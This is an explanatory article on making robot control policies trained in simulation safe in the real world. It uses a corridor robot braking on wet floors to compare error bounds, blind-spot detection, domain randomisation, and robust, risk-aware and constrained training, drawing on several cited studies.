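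A corridor version of their example shows why the bound cannot be lower without more information. Suppose the simulated floor always grips, but each step on the real floor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the robot into somebody. After 1,000 steps, 63% of real runs and none of the simulated runs will have ended in a collision. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress must come from changing how simulators learn rather than from a tighter analysis of the gap.

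However, the real failure rate reaches the bound only if every mismatch leads to a failure that the simulator missed. Most mismatches are harmless, and some may make the robot safer. The bound also counts a 1 mm position error as much as a collision. If a simulator is always wrong by 1 mm, ε is 1 and the bound on the failure rate is 100%, even if the robot is perfectly safe.

A low ε measured on dry days doesn't show that the policy is safe in rain. The bound applies only if the simulator's error stays within ε in every state the robot might reach, and on a wet floor the simulator would be wrong almost every time the robot brakes hard.

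Engineers can avoid the compounding by comparing the results of whole runs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) bounds the real failure rate by the simulated rate plus a single allowance, α, for the gap between them. This is more practical than checking every step, but α has to be right for the conditions where the robot will work, and an estimate from dry crossings does not cover wet ones.

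### Why the policy gives no warning

A policy produces an action for any input, however unfamiliar. Many policies score each possible action and convert the scores into probabilities. If "keep rolling" gets 98%, the policy strongly favours rolling over braking, but rolling is not necessarily 98% likely to be safe. If a raindrop on the sensor hides a person, the policy will give rolling as high a probability as it would in an empty corridor. Its training did not reward it for recognising unfamiliar situations.

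A model's written reasoning may not reveal that its next move is dangerous. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's lava-world runs, GPT-5-mini wrote that it was "directly underneath the clear gap" when it was still below a lava cell, then moved up into the lava.

Comparing several policies can give some warning of danger. In CoinRun, Kenton and colleagues trained five agents separately and measured how much they disagreed about the reward still to come. For agents trained on ten levels, this disagreement helped predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less ten steps ahead or when the agents had trained on more levels. At ten decisions a second, one step's warning would leave the corridor robot only 0.15 m in which to react.

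Even a good measure of uncertainty can fail if all the policies lack the same information. For example, five policies that cannot detect water may all treat a wet floor as safe.

### When wet and dry look the same

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. When it meets an ambulance on a real road, it confidently drives on instead of pulling over. In their longer study, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), they suppose that the car cannot tell an ambulance from a large white car. No amount of practice in that simulator would teach it to respond to them differently.

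They define a blind spot as an observation for which the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that could produce that observation. The corridor robot has a blind spot whenever it nears a person on a floor that looks dry, because it brakes late, which is unacceptable if the floor has an invisible film of water.

Although one unacceptable outcome proves that an observation is a blind spot, many acceptable outcomes cannot prove that it is safe. For example, if one crossing in a hundred is wet, there is a 37% chance that a hundred test crossings will all be dry.

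Retraining in the real corridor would not fully solve this problem. Unless the robot can infer the grip from something else, such as earlier wheel slip, it has to respond to both floors the same way. It can brake early every day and lose time, or brake late every day and sometimes hit people. Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose leaving the policy as it is and training a second model to predict when the robot should ask a person for help.

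### Finding blind spots with human feedback

This second model is trained on feedback from an expert who can see the missing feature. The expert either watches the robot and corrects unacceptable actions, or demonstrates the task while the robot compares each of the expert's actions with the one it would have chosen. Demonstrations are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because the robot's choice may differ from the expert's and still be acceptable.

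An algorithm then estimates how reliable the feedback is and combines it into one label for each observation, "safe" or "blind spot". A classifier trained on these labels predicts blind spots in observations the expert never judged. Because blind spots are rare, the researchers give them extra weight in training and then adjust the threshold at which the robot asks for help.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple games, with a program acting as the expert. In their version of Flappy Bird, the bird has to fly low near copper pipes and high near steel ones, but the agent cannot tell the two materials apart. The table shows the results when the expert objected only to the more serious mistakes.

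| When the agent asked for help | Average reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| When a model trained on corrections predicted a blind spot | −125 | 14% |
| When a model trained on demonstrations predicted a blind spot | −186 | 23% |
| The same, after the expert reviewed the differences | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the performance gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. But it still performed far worse than an agent that always asked.

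Reviewing the demonstrations led to worse results than never asking for help. The expert had flown low from the start, and the review marked those early situations as safe. The agent therefore did not ask for help, flew high, and met dangers that the demonstrations had not covered. A careful human driver could cause the same problem in the corridor. If the driver always slows down early on a wet floor, the robot never gets feedback on braking late.

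Corrections can leave a similar gap, because the expert steps in before the agent reaches the most dangerous states. The researchers reduced this gap by estimating where the agent would have gone next and marking those states as dangerous too. In Flappy Bird, this brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asked.

More accurate labels did not always make the agent safer. In the other game, Catcher, the agent catches falling fruit but cannot tell good fruit from bad. When the researchers replaced a perfect expert with one whose actions were acceptable but not always the best, the accuracy of the combined labels rose from 48% to 93%, but the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10. The method underestimated how common blind spots were, so the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. Asking too rarely is also the more serious error for the corridor robot, because an unnecessary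 question delays it by a few seconds, while a missed blind spot may injure somebody.

These results come from toy games with an expert that responds instantly. A person watching the corridor robot would need time to react, and at 1.5 m/s the robot covers the 0.30 m braking distance in 0.2 seconds. The method also assumes that blind spots tend to coincide with something the robot can observe. For example, an ambulance is usually large, and a wet floor may coincide with an open door or people in dripping coats. If a slippery film forms on a day when everything looks normal, the second model has no cue to detect it from either.

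## Does training in many varied simulations cover rain?

The corridor robot trained only on dry simulated floors, so it learned nothing about wet ones. An obvious remedy is to make some of the simulated floors slippery. Domain randomisation does this on a large scale by training the robot in thousands of simulated worlds whose physics and appearance vary at random, in the hope that some of them will resemble the real world closely enough. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most widely adopted method of moving a policy from a simulator to a robot.

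### How domain randomisation works

Engineers first choose which properties of the simulator to vary. The list in *PGTT* (2025), which describes a walking robot for stairs and rough ground, is typical: the masses of the robot's parts, the strength of its motors, the friction in its joints, the friction of the ground, and random errors in every sensor reading. The engineers then set a range for each property. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws one value from every range, and the robot spends that run in the resulting world. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over all these worlds. If ξ stands for one set of drawn values and p(ξ) for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy π that maximises

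E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where J(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of π in the world ξ.

Graphics processors make it easy to train a robot in many varied simulations. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) trained a four-legged robot in 4,096 simulations at once, with foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and a random shove every 10 to 15 seconds.

How the values are spread within a range also matters. The standard software used for *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) draws static friction (the grip before a slide) and dynamic friction (the grip during one) separately, then lowers the dynamic value if it exceeds the static one. If both ranges are the same, half of the simulated floors get equal values, so a wheel on them loses no grip when it starts to slide. The bicycle's engineers changed the order of the draws to prevent this.

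### A range that misses the wet floor

Suppose the corridor engineers vary friction from 0.4 to 1.2 in training. On the slipperiest of these floors, the robot needs 0.29 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. It already brakes 0.30 m from a person, which leaves at least 1 cm to spare on every training floor, so nothing in the new training corrects this behavior. On the real wet floor, where friction is 0.25, the robot still hits the person at 0.88 m/s.

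The table compares this range with three others, on the assumption that the robot always brakes at 0.30 m and picks the highest speed, up to 1.5 m/s, from which it can stop in time on every training floor.

| Friction in training | Stopping distance from 1.5 m/s on the slipperiest floor | Speed chosen | Time to cross 30 m | Result on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 only | 0.16 m | 1.50 m/s | 20 s | Hits at 0.88 m/s |
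| 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.29 m | 1.50 m/s | 20 s | Hits at 0.88 m/s |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.57 m | 1.08 m/s | 28 s | Stops |
| 0.05 to 1.5 | 2.29 m | 0.54 m/s | 55 s | Stops |

Training on the widest range of simulated conditions makes the robot safe on the wet floor, but it also slows the robot to about a third of its old speed in a dry corridor, because it cannot tell whether the floor is wet or dry.

### What the average hides

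Domain randomisation maximises the average reward across the training floors, which can be high even if the robot fails to stop on some of them. Suppose the friction coefficient ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, with every value equally likely. At 1.5 m/s, the robot fails to stop on floors with friction below 0.38, which make up 18% of the draws. If somebody stands in its way on one crossing in ten, it hits a person on 1.8% of its simulated crossings. With a penalty of 100 points per collision, this reduces the reward by an average of 1.8 points per crossing. Slowing to 1.08 m/s would prevent these collisions but reduce the reward by 7.7 points because the crossing would take longer. Training therefore favours the faster policy even though the range includes wet floors, and on a real wet day the robot hits somebody on one crossing in ten.

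A larger collision penalty can fix this, although it could not in the dry simulator. At 1,000 points per collision, the fast policy loses 18 points per crossing, so the slow policy scores higher. Engineers can also simulate slippery floors more often, or optimise the worst outcomes instead of the average.

### Properties that nobody varied

If the engineers don't think to vary friction, varying other properties may not help at all. They could train the robot with a thousand different masses, but mass cancels out of the stopping distance, so every version would stop in 0.16 m on the dry simulated floor and the policy would learn nothing about longer slides.

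Sensors have a similar problem. A policy trained without simulated sensor errors doesn't learn that an image of an empty corridor might be wrong. The usual remedy is to add small random errors to every reading. Such errors tend to cancel out over several images, whereas a drop on the lens can hide the same part of the view in image after image. Training with this kind of sensor noise could therefore still leave the robot unprepared for a wet lens.

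Cha and colleagues point out that changing a simulator's parameters is mathematically equivalent to adding certain disturbances to the forces at the robot's joints. The parameters engineers vary can produce only some of the possible disturbances, and training transfers to the real robot only if the real disturbance is among them.

They tested this on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 m tall that weighs about 100 kg. In simulation, a policy with ordinary domain randomisation completed 94.1% of its runs when conditions stayed within the training ranges and 89.5% when the team widened every range by 10%. The team then added springs to the joints, which nobody had varied in training. The robot collapsed under two of three separately trained policies and made no progress under the third, although it was commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s.

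Cha and colleagues propose disturbing the joints directly. At the start of each run, their program gives a small neural network random weights. The network then disturbs the joints according to how the robot is moving. Nobody has to decide what physical cause the disturbance represents. With this training, the simulated robot still moved at 0.36 m/s with springs in its joints. On a real gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained this way stayed upright, while every policy trained with ordinary randomisation fell.

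So random disturbances can prepare a robot for some hazards nobody listed, but they have to be large enough. The corridor's wet floor removes braking force equal to 45% of the robot's weight. The pushes on TOCABI's body reached at most 80 N, or about 8% of its weight, though its joints also received separate disturbances. Disturbing the joints does not prepare a robot for a drop of water on its lens.

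### Too narrow or too wide?

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that randomisation can help when the real robot falls within or near the trained range, but that it guarantees nothing under arbitrary conditions. It also warns that "broader is not always better", since a policy trained for very different conditions may be overcautious in ordinary ones. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) adds that very wide ranges can make the task too hard to learn or the resulting policy unstable. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that the policy is an average solution, not one tailored to a particular robot and place.

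The textbook recommends measuring the important properties first and then randomising only what remains uncertain. For the corridor, that would mean measuring the floor's friction both dry and wet. Even then, choosing what to vary involves some trial and error. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* found no clear benefit from varying the motor settings.

### A two-legged robot on a slippery floor

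The most direct test of this choice for slippery floors comes from November 2026. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained policies for TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg and balances on feet that are little more than points. They tried two difficult conditions, a slippery floor and a 15 kg load, and compared five methods:

- **Narrow range:** Training varied friction from 0.4 to 1.2 and the load from −1 to 3 kg, so both test conditions lay outside the range.
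- **Wide range:** Training varied friction from 0.05 to 1.5 and the load from −1 to 20 kg, so both lay inside it.
- **Rapid motor adaptation:** The policy trained on the wide range but also estimated the current conditions from the robot's recent movements.
- **System identification:** The team estimated the real friction and load from recorded movements, then trained a policy in a simulator with those values.
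- **Learned dynamics model:** In the team's own method, a neural network learned how the robot moves in the new conditions, and the policy practised inside that network.

The team trained the policies in one simulator and tested them in another, where the slippery floor had a friction coefficient of 0.25, the same as the corridor's wet floor. Each test lasted 1,000 seconds, with a new walking command every 10 seconds. The table gives the share of these 10-second segments that the robot completed without failing, averaged over three training runs.

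| Method | Friction of 0.25 | Load of 15 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 54% | 3% |
| Wide range | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 95% | 70% |
| System identification | 0% | 96% |
| Learned dynamics model | 99% | 97% |

Under the load, the robot trained on the wide range walked on its knees, which lowered its centre of mass and kept it stable. It scored 0% because Dai and colleagues wanted upright walking and counted this as a failure. On the slippery floor it crouched in a similar way. The ranking therefore depends on what counts as success. A robot that shuffles on its knees may well be safer for people nearby than one that walks upright but falls about half the time, as the narrow-range robot did.

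The reward may also have encouraged the knee-walking. Its penalty for touching the ground with anything other than the feet had a weight of only 0.25, compared with 1.5 for keeping to the commanded speed. The wide range covered heavy loads as well as slippery floors, so the experiment does not show whether a wide friction range alone would have made the robot crouch. Rapid motor adaptation used the same wide range and reached 95%, which suggests that the wide range can work if the robot can adjust its behaviour to the floor.

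System identification failed on the slippery floor for a different reason. It estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 instead of 0.25. Dai and colleagues attribute the method's limitations to bias in the estimated values. Another possible factor is that friction limits a robot's movements only when a foot is close to slipping. The method did well with a heavy load, which affects every step. In the corridor, an error like this would be worse than no estimate. A robot that assumed a friction coefficient of 0.89 would expect to stop in 0.13 m. If it waited until it was that close to the person before braking on the wet floor, it would hit them at 1.27 m/s.

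Dai and colleagues' method came first in both conditions, but its small lead on the slippery floor could be due to chance. Rapid motor adaptation's 95% result there varied by about five percentage points between training runs.

### Thirty minutes on oil

The learned dynamics model is a neural network that takes the robot's last 16 states and actions and predicts its next state. In effect it is a second simulator, learned from data instead of written by engineers. The method has four steps:

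1. Train the policy and the dynamics model together in an ordinary simulator.
2. Record about 30 minutes of the real robot's movements in the new conditions.
3. Retrain the dynamics model on the recordings, so that its predictions fit those conditions.
4. Let the policy practise inside the retrained model, without further use of the real robot.

For the second step, the team used 20 different policies, chosen from versions saved at various stages of training. Variety matters because the model can be badly wrong about movements missing from its training data. One model, trained on data from a single finished policy, predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the simulator. With the amount of data held fixed, policies trained in a model built from one policy's movements earned a normalised reward of 0.15, compared with 0.90 when the movements came from 320 policies.

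The model can still be wrong, so training subtracts points when the predictions from its several heads differ. In a separate simulated test on the slippery floor, this penalty raised the success rate from 77.6% to 93.6%, while a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 60.4%. Practice runs inside the model also have to be short, because small prediction errors build up over time. The success rate was 93.6% with 2-second runs and 12.6% with 20-second runs.

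The team then put the real robot on a plastic sheet coated with oil. The narrow-range policy failed every trial. The adapted policy succeeded in all five of its trials on oil and in four of five with the load. This is encouraging, but a policy that succeeds 55% of the time would pass all five trials about one time in twenty. The team also did not test rapid motor adaptation, which came closest in simulation, on the real robot, and the paper gives no friction measurement for the oiled sheet.

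The larger limitation is that the 30 minutes of data came from the slippery surface itself, so the robot had to walk on oil with policies not yet suited to it before it could learn to walk there well. Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as future work. The corridor engineers could do something similar by closing the corridor, wetting the floor and letting the robot drive on it for half an hour, which is about 90 crossings at full speed. That would be a sensible precaution against rain through a visible door, but it would not prepare the robot for a slick film that nobody thought to put on the floor. The resulting policy would also be tailored to wet floors, so the robot would need a way to determine when to use it.

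### Are more training worlds safer?

Once designers have the right range of conditions, they must decide how many simulated worlds to draw from it. In a 2019 Oxford study, agents trained on up to 1,000 small grids could still step into lava on new ones. Kenton and colleagues, who ran the study, counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching lava as a catastrophe. Agents that failed to reach the goal often touched lava. The researchers also cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly to similar grids, but only after training on 10,000 of them.

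With more than 100 training grids, agents with the blocking classifier solved fewer new grids than standard agents. A summary by the Oxford research group OATML also suggests that averaging several agents helped so little in CoinRun because the average may switch between the agents' plans from one step to the next. This switching matters more in a game with momentum, and a braking robot could have the same problem.

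These experiments varied only the layout. Sampling more friction values from a fixed range fills in the range but does not extend it. If friction is drawn from between 0.4 and 1.2, no simulated floor will have a friction of 0.25, whether there are four thousand floors or four million.

### Can training on dry floors sometimes be better?

Adding difficult conditions to training can make a policy worse, even when it will face those conditions later. Bono, Madan and colleagues tested this in 60 variants of the video games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout (*The Indoor-Training Effect*, 2024). In one set of variants, they added random noise to the probabilities that determine what happens next, so a ghost in Pac-Man might occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach. They trained some agents in the noisy game and others in the original, then tested both groups in the noisy game. The agents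 trained in the original game often scored higher.

The researchers named the effect after tennis, where a beginner may learn the strokes faster indoors, away from the wind. The effect also appeared with changes that make more sense within a game, such as ghosts that teleport.

Training without noise tended to work at least as well when both groups of agents had explored mostly the same situations and actions, but training in the noisy game tended to work better when they had explored different ones. In an MIT news release that Lab Manager reprinted as *New Training Approach Could Help AI Agents Perform Better in Uncertainty*, Bono compares the second case to a player who practises only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outdoors.

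A dry floor may be a good place for the corridor robot to learn to steer and to predict where people will walk, but it never requires the robot to brake early, 0.46 m from somebody. A reasonable compromise is to start on dry floors and add slippery ones gradually. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* describes this approach, called curriculum learning, as a common way to make wide ranges of conditions easier to learn.

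Bono and colleagues point out that they tested only video games and mainly used simple learning methods, although a supplementary test with a neural network gave similar results. They also compared average scores, not how often the agents died. Finishing a game of Pac-Man earned 500 points, so an agent could raise its average by finishing more often even if it also died more often. The result is a reason to experiment with the order of training, but not to leave wet floors out of it.

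### Simulators that generate weather

Engineers can lower the friction value in a simulator in seconds, but making a simulated corridor look wet is much harder. Real recordings of bad weather are also scarce. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAWG*, call this scarcity the main obstacle to reliable perception for self-driving cars in bad weather. Their system is one of several that use learned video models to add it artificially.

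*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a video of a sunny drive into one with rain, snow or fog, including splashes from tyres and reflections on the road. Hardly any pairs of videos show the same drive in both clear and bad weather, which would make this easy for a model to learn, so the team created pairs from real bad-weather videos. They used other AI models to make an artificial clear version of each video, then trained their model to recover the real one. In later rounds of training, they replaced the artificial clear versions with more realistic ones that the model had produced itself.

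A video model can also invent or alter objects. If it erases a pedestrian from a video but the labels still mark one there, a detector trained on that video may learn to report pedestrians where there are none. Ning and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding the model for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians where they were. The average overlap with the original rose from 0.54 to 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. They tested how realistic the videos looked and how well the scene was preserved, but not whether a car trained on the videos drives more safely in rain.

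The method is designed to preserve the original movement of the traffic, which is useful for training a detector but risky for training a policy. In the converted video, cars brake on a wet road as they did on the dry one. If the corridor engineers made training data this way, the robot would see itself stop in 0.16 m on a floor covered with puddles. It could learn that a wet-looking floor needs no extra caution, which is worse than never having seen one.

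The driverless taxi company Waymo uses a more interactive system called the World Model, which Waymo (2026) describes as a "hyper-realistic" simulator that responds to the car's driving and generates both camera images and lidar data. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3's successor lets users change the weather while a simulation runs, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*. Waymo's engineers can request rain or snow in plain language, and the company's examples include a tornado, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. Waymo presents the system as a way to prepare its cars for events that are almost impossible to record in large numbers.

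These examples are good evidence that Waymo can simulate what rare weather looks like to a car's sensors. But the announcement does not mention tyre grip or braking distances, or compare cars trained with and without the generated weather. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) had already said that its cars handled rain, fog and sandstorms. Even so, the company suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service during a storm in November 2026, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported.

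Generated images would help the corridor robot most if the engineers changed the friction along with them. If they varied the two independently, a shiny floor would be just as likely to grip well as a dull one, and the robot would learn to ignore the shine. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns more generally that implausible combinations of values can teach a policy to disregard differences that matter. But shine should not predict friction perfectly, because some wet tiles grip well and some films of water are invisible. Some simulated floors should therefore look dry but be slippery, so that the robot does not learn to treat a dull floor as proof of good grip.

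## Can training for the worst case protect the robot?

Domain randomisation can leave the corridor robot driving too fast even when some of its training floors are slippery, because the many floors with good grip outweigh the few without. Robust training scores a policy by its result in the worst of a set of possible worlds, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for a bad one. If 𝒫 is the set and J(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π in world P, training looks for the policy that achieves

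max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

Engineers usually build the set around one simulator, including every world whose transition probabilities lie within a chosen distance of the simulator's. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) limits how much each probability can change. Many methods also let the worst case differ for every combination of state and action. According to *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the calculation is in general intractable without this simplification. However, the simplification can make the imagined world harsher than any real one, with a floor that is slippery wherever the robot brakes and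 grippy everywhere else.

In the corridor, robust training changes the choice of speed. Suppose again that friction ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, that the robot loses 1 point per second and 100 per collision, and that somebody stands in its way on one crossing in ten. Averaged over all the floors, 1.5 m/s scores better than 1.08 m/s. On the slipperiest floor, the fast policy loses an average of 30 points, 20 for time and 10 for collisions, while the slow one loses 27.7, all for time. Robust training therefore picks the slow policy, by a margin of only 2.3 points. If somebody were in the way on one crossing in twenty, the fast policy would lose an average of 25 points on that floor and robust training would pick it instead, because the method considers only the worst floor but still averages over the crossings on it.

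### The worst few per cent

A less extreme measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. For a total reward R and a share α,

CVaR(R) = max over η of E[η − max(η − R, 0)/α]

The best η is the cut-off between the worst fraction α of outcomes and the rest. The formula gives the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst outcome as α shrinks towards zero.

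In a simpler scoring of the corridor, a fast policy earns 10 points on a dry run and −200 on a wet one, and a slow policy earns 5 on either. If it rains in 2% of training runs, the worst 5% of the fast policy's runs are the 2% that are wet and another 3% that are dry, so their average score is (2 × −200 + 3 × 10)/5 = −74.

| Policy | Average, rain in 2% of runs | Worst-5% average, rain in 2% of runs | Either measure, no rain |
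|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.8 | −74 | 10 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fast policy scores better on the ordinary average, but the slow policy scores better on the average of the worst 5% of runs (CVaR). CVaR is also far more sensitive to rare rain. The slow policy scores better on CVaR if more than one training run in 840 is wet, but on the ordinary average only if more than one in 42 is.

With no rain in training, the fast policy scores best on both measures, and would at any other value of α, because even the worst 5% of runs are dry. Being cautious about bad outcomes helps only if the training worlds include similar ones.

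### A limit on collisions

Constrained training keeps collisions out of the reward altogether. It gives them a separate cost C and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

max over π of J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

With a limit on how often the robot may hit somebody, nobody has to decide how many seconds a collision is worth. The fast policy in the first example hits somebody on 1.8% of its simulated crossings, so a limit of 0.1% rules it out however much time it saves.

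A policy can meet a limit on its average collision rate and still be dangerous in one condition. The fast policy would meet a limit of 2%, although it hits somebody on one crossing in ten when the floor is slippery. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by requiring the policy to stay within the limit under the worst model in the set. In a simulator with only dry floors, the fast policy has no collisions and passes both tests.

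### Turning disagreement into caution

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) combines constrained training with domain randomisation, and gives a small example of why randomisation alone can fail. In every simulator, one action leads to harm 51% of the time and another 50%. The limit is 51%, and the first action earns more reward, so training picks it. In reality both actions are one percentage point worse, so the chosen action leads to harm 52% of the time and breaks the limit. No mixture of the simulators would have revealed the problem, because they all share the same error.

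Their remedy relies on the tendency of randomised simulators to disagree in situations that are hard to predict. At each training step, the program gives the same state and action to several simulators and compares the next states they predict. It adds up the variances of the predictions and multiplies the total by a weight, λ:

penalised cost = cost + λ × disagreement

The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the simulators are unreliable. Eight simulators were enough in the tests, and training took only slightly longer than with ordinary randomisation.

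As and colleagues also prove a guarantee. The real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term proportional to the distance between the real and simulated next states. If the penalty is at least as large as that term, a policy that meets the limit in simulation also meets it in reality. Since nobody can measure the real distance in advance, disagreement has to stand in for it, which requires several assumptions:

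- The real dynamics lie close to the average of the simulators.
- The simulators do not all agree, since the penalty would then be zero however wrong they were.
- The expected cost varies smoothly with the state.
- At least one policy can meet the penalised limit.

Even then, the bound on the distance includes an allowance for the mismatch between the simulators and reality, and adding simulators does not shrink that allowance.

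The corridor robot could easily violate the first assumption. Suppose its simulators vary friction from 0.4 to 1.2. To stop from 1.5 m/s within 0.30 m, the robot has to slow down at 3.75 m/s², and every simulated floor has enough grip for that. A robot that brakes at this rate stops the same way in every simulator, so the penalty is zero. The real wet floor allows only 2.5 m/s², so the robot slides into the person.

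### A race car and a four-legged robot

The results on real robots are nevertheless encouraging. In one task, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with larger penalties for harder collisions. In the other, a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow walking commands without moving any joint too close to its limit, where its legs might hit each other. As and colleagues ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

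SPiDR's policies met the limit on both robots. Policies from ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but broke it by a wide margin in reality. Despite SPiDR's extra caution, the Go1 walked about as well with either method, and the car scored higher with SPiDR because the randomised policy often overshot the goal. But none of the tests were in rain, and the Go1's limit concerned damage to the robot, not to people.

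A simulated version of the car task is closer to the corridor's problem. The training simulators left out the forces between tyre and ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to meet the limit. Ordinary randomisation failed even with a throttle range four times as wide. A penalty on disagreement can therefore give some protection against an effect that none of the training simulators includes, perhaps because hard driving causes both disagreement between simulators and tyre slip.

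Choosing λ is a weak point. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the corridor engineers did this during a dry month, they would remove the margin the robot needs when it rains.

### Larger shifts

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, compared SPiDR with other methods on two simulated tasks whose test conditions went beyond the training ranges. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting vases or entering hazard zones. In the second, an automated car followed a human-driven one, with a penalty that rose as a rear-end collision came closer. Their own method estimates the current conditions from recent experience and acts more cautiously while it has little data.

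| Training method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Driving cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (one set of conditions) | 91.4 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| Adversarial training | 12.9 | 24.1 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 49.6 | 8.9 | 16.8 |

Adversarial training exposes the policy to disturbances designed to do the most harm. In the navigation task, the policy trained this way lost most of the reward and still went far over the cost limit, probably because the training disturbed the agent's observations, while the tests changed its mass, motors and damping.

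SPiDR came much closer to the limits, but it sometimes stopped the agent entirely, which reduces both cost and reward. Han and Feng explain that its penalty can make the agent too cautious when the training ranges are wide.

For the navigation task, Han and Feng also tested mild, medium and high shifts. They multiplied the agent's mass by 0.5 to 1.5 in training and by up to 2.0 in all three tests. They multiplied one kind of joint damping by 0.6 to 1.0 in training, and by 0.7 to 1.0, 0.5 to 1.0 and 0.3 to 1.3 in the tests. Costs generally rose and rewards fell as the shift grew, though their own method met the limit at every level. Their safety proof does not cover that result, because it assumes that the real conditions fall within the training distribution.

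The driving test included less grip and weaker brakes than training did, but its slipperiest road had a friction coefficient of 0.6, more than twice that of the corridor's wet floor. Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as from dry to icy pavement, to future work.

*RobustRLlib* tested 17 robust methods, including SPiDR, under 273 combinations of disturbances. The robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both groups did markedly worse as the shifts grew. The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well, so engineers cannot choose a method on that basis.

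### How cautious should a walking robot be?

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a four-legged robot at several levels of caution, with a smaller α making the policy more cautious. Each policy maximised its average reward while keeping its CVaR above a minimum that rose as the policy improved. Maximising CVaR directly tends to slow learning, because the policy learns less from its successes. For comparison, the team also trained an ordinary policy on average reward alone.

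Zeng and Dixit trained the policies on flat simulated ground, varying the joint settings and sensor noise but not deliberately varying friction. They then tested the policies in eight unfamiliar simulated conditions. The most cautious policy, with α = 0.05, did best with drifting sensor readings, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes. With drift or delay, its average reward was nearly twice that of the ordinary policy. A policy with α = 0.25 did best when friction varied between 0.3 and 0.7 and when the robot often received old sensor readings. The ordinary policy did best on a slope and with altered joint settings.

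The friction result suggests that training worlds need to include a similar bad outcome, but not necessarily the same cause. Noise and varied joints may have made the robot stumble in training, and a gait that can recover from stumbles may also recover from some slips. Similarly, simulating weak brakes could teach the corridor robot to brake early, even if nobody thought to simulate water.

The team also ran 15 trials of each policy on each of three real surfaces with a Unitree Go2.

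| Policy | Time on flat ground | Success on a ramp | Success on turf with hidden cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 18.0 s | 55% | 85% |
| α = 0.25 | 15.0 s | 70% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 12.0 s | 30% | 55% |

The most cautious policy took such short steps that it failed to climb the ramp in 30% of its trials. It succeeded 15 percentage points less often than the α = 0.25 policy, but that is a difference of only about two trials and could be chance. The ordinary policy's poor result on the ramp is harder to attribute to chance.

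Since no policy was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit added a selector that tries each one, records the reward, and increasingly uses the one with the best record. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On the turf, the α = 0.05 policy had the highest success rate, but the selector rejected it. It split its choices between the two policies that failed more often, because they earned more reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the selector does not account for risk. In the corridor, a selector like this would also have to try the fast policy on the wet floor to learn that it is dangerous.

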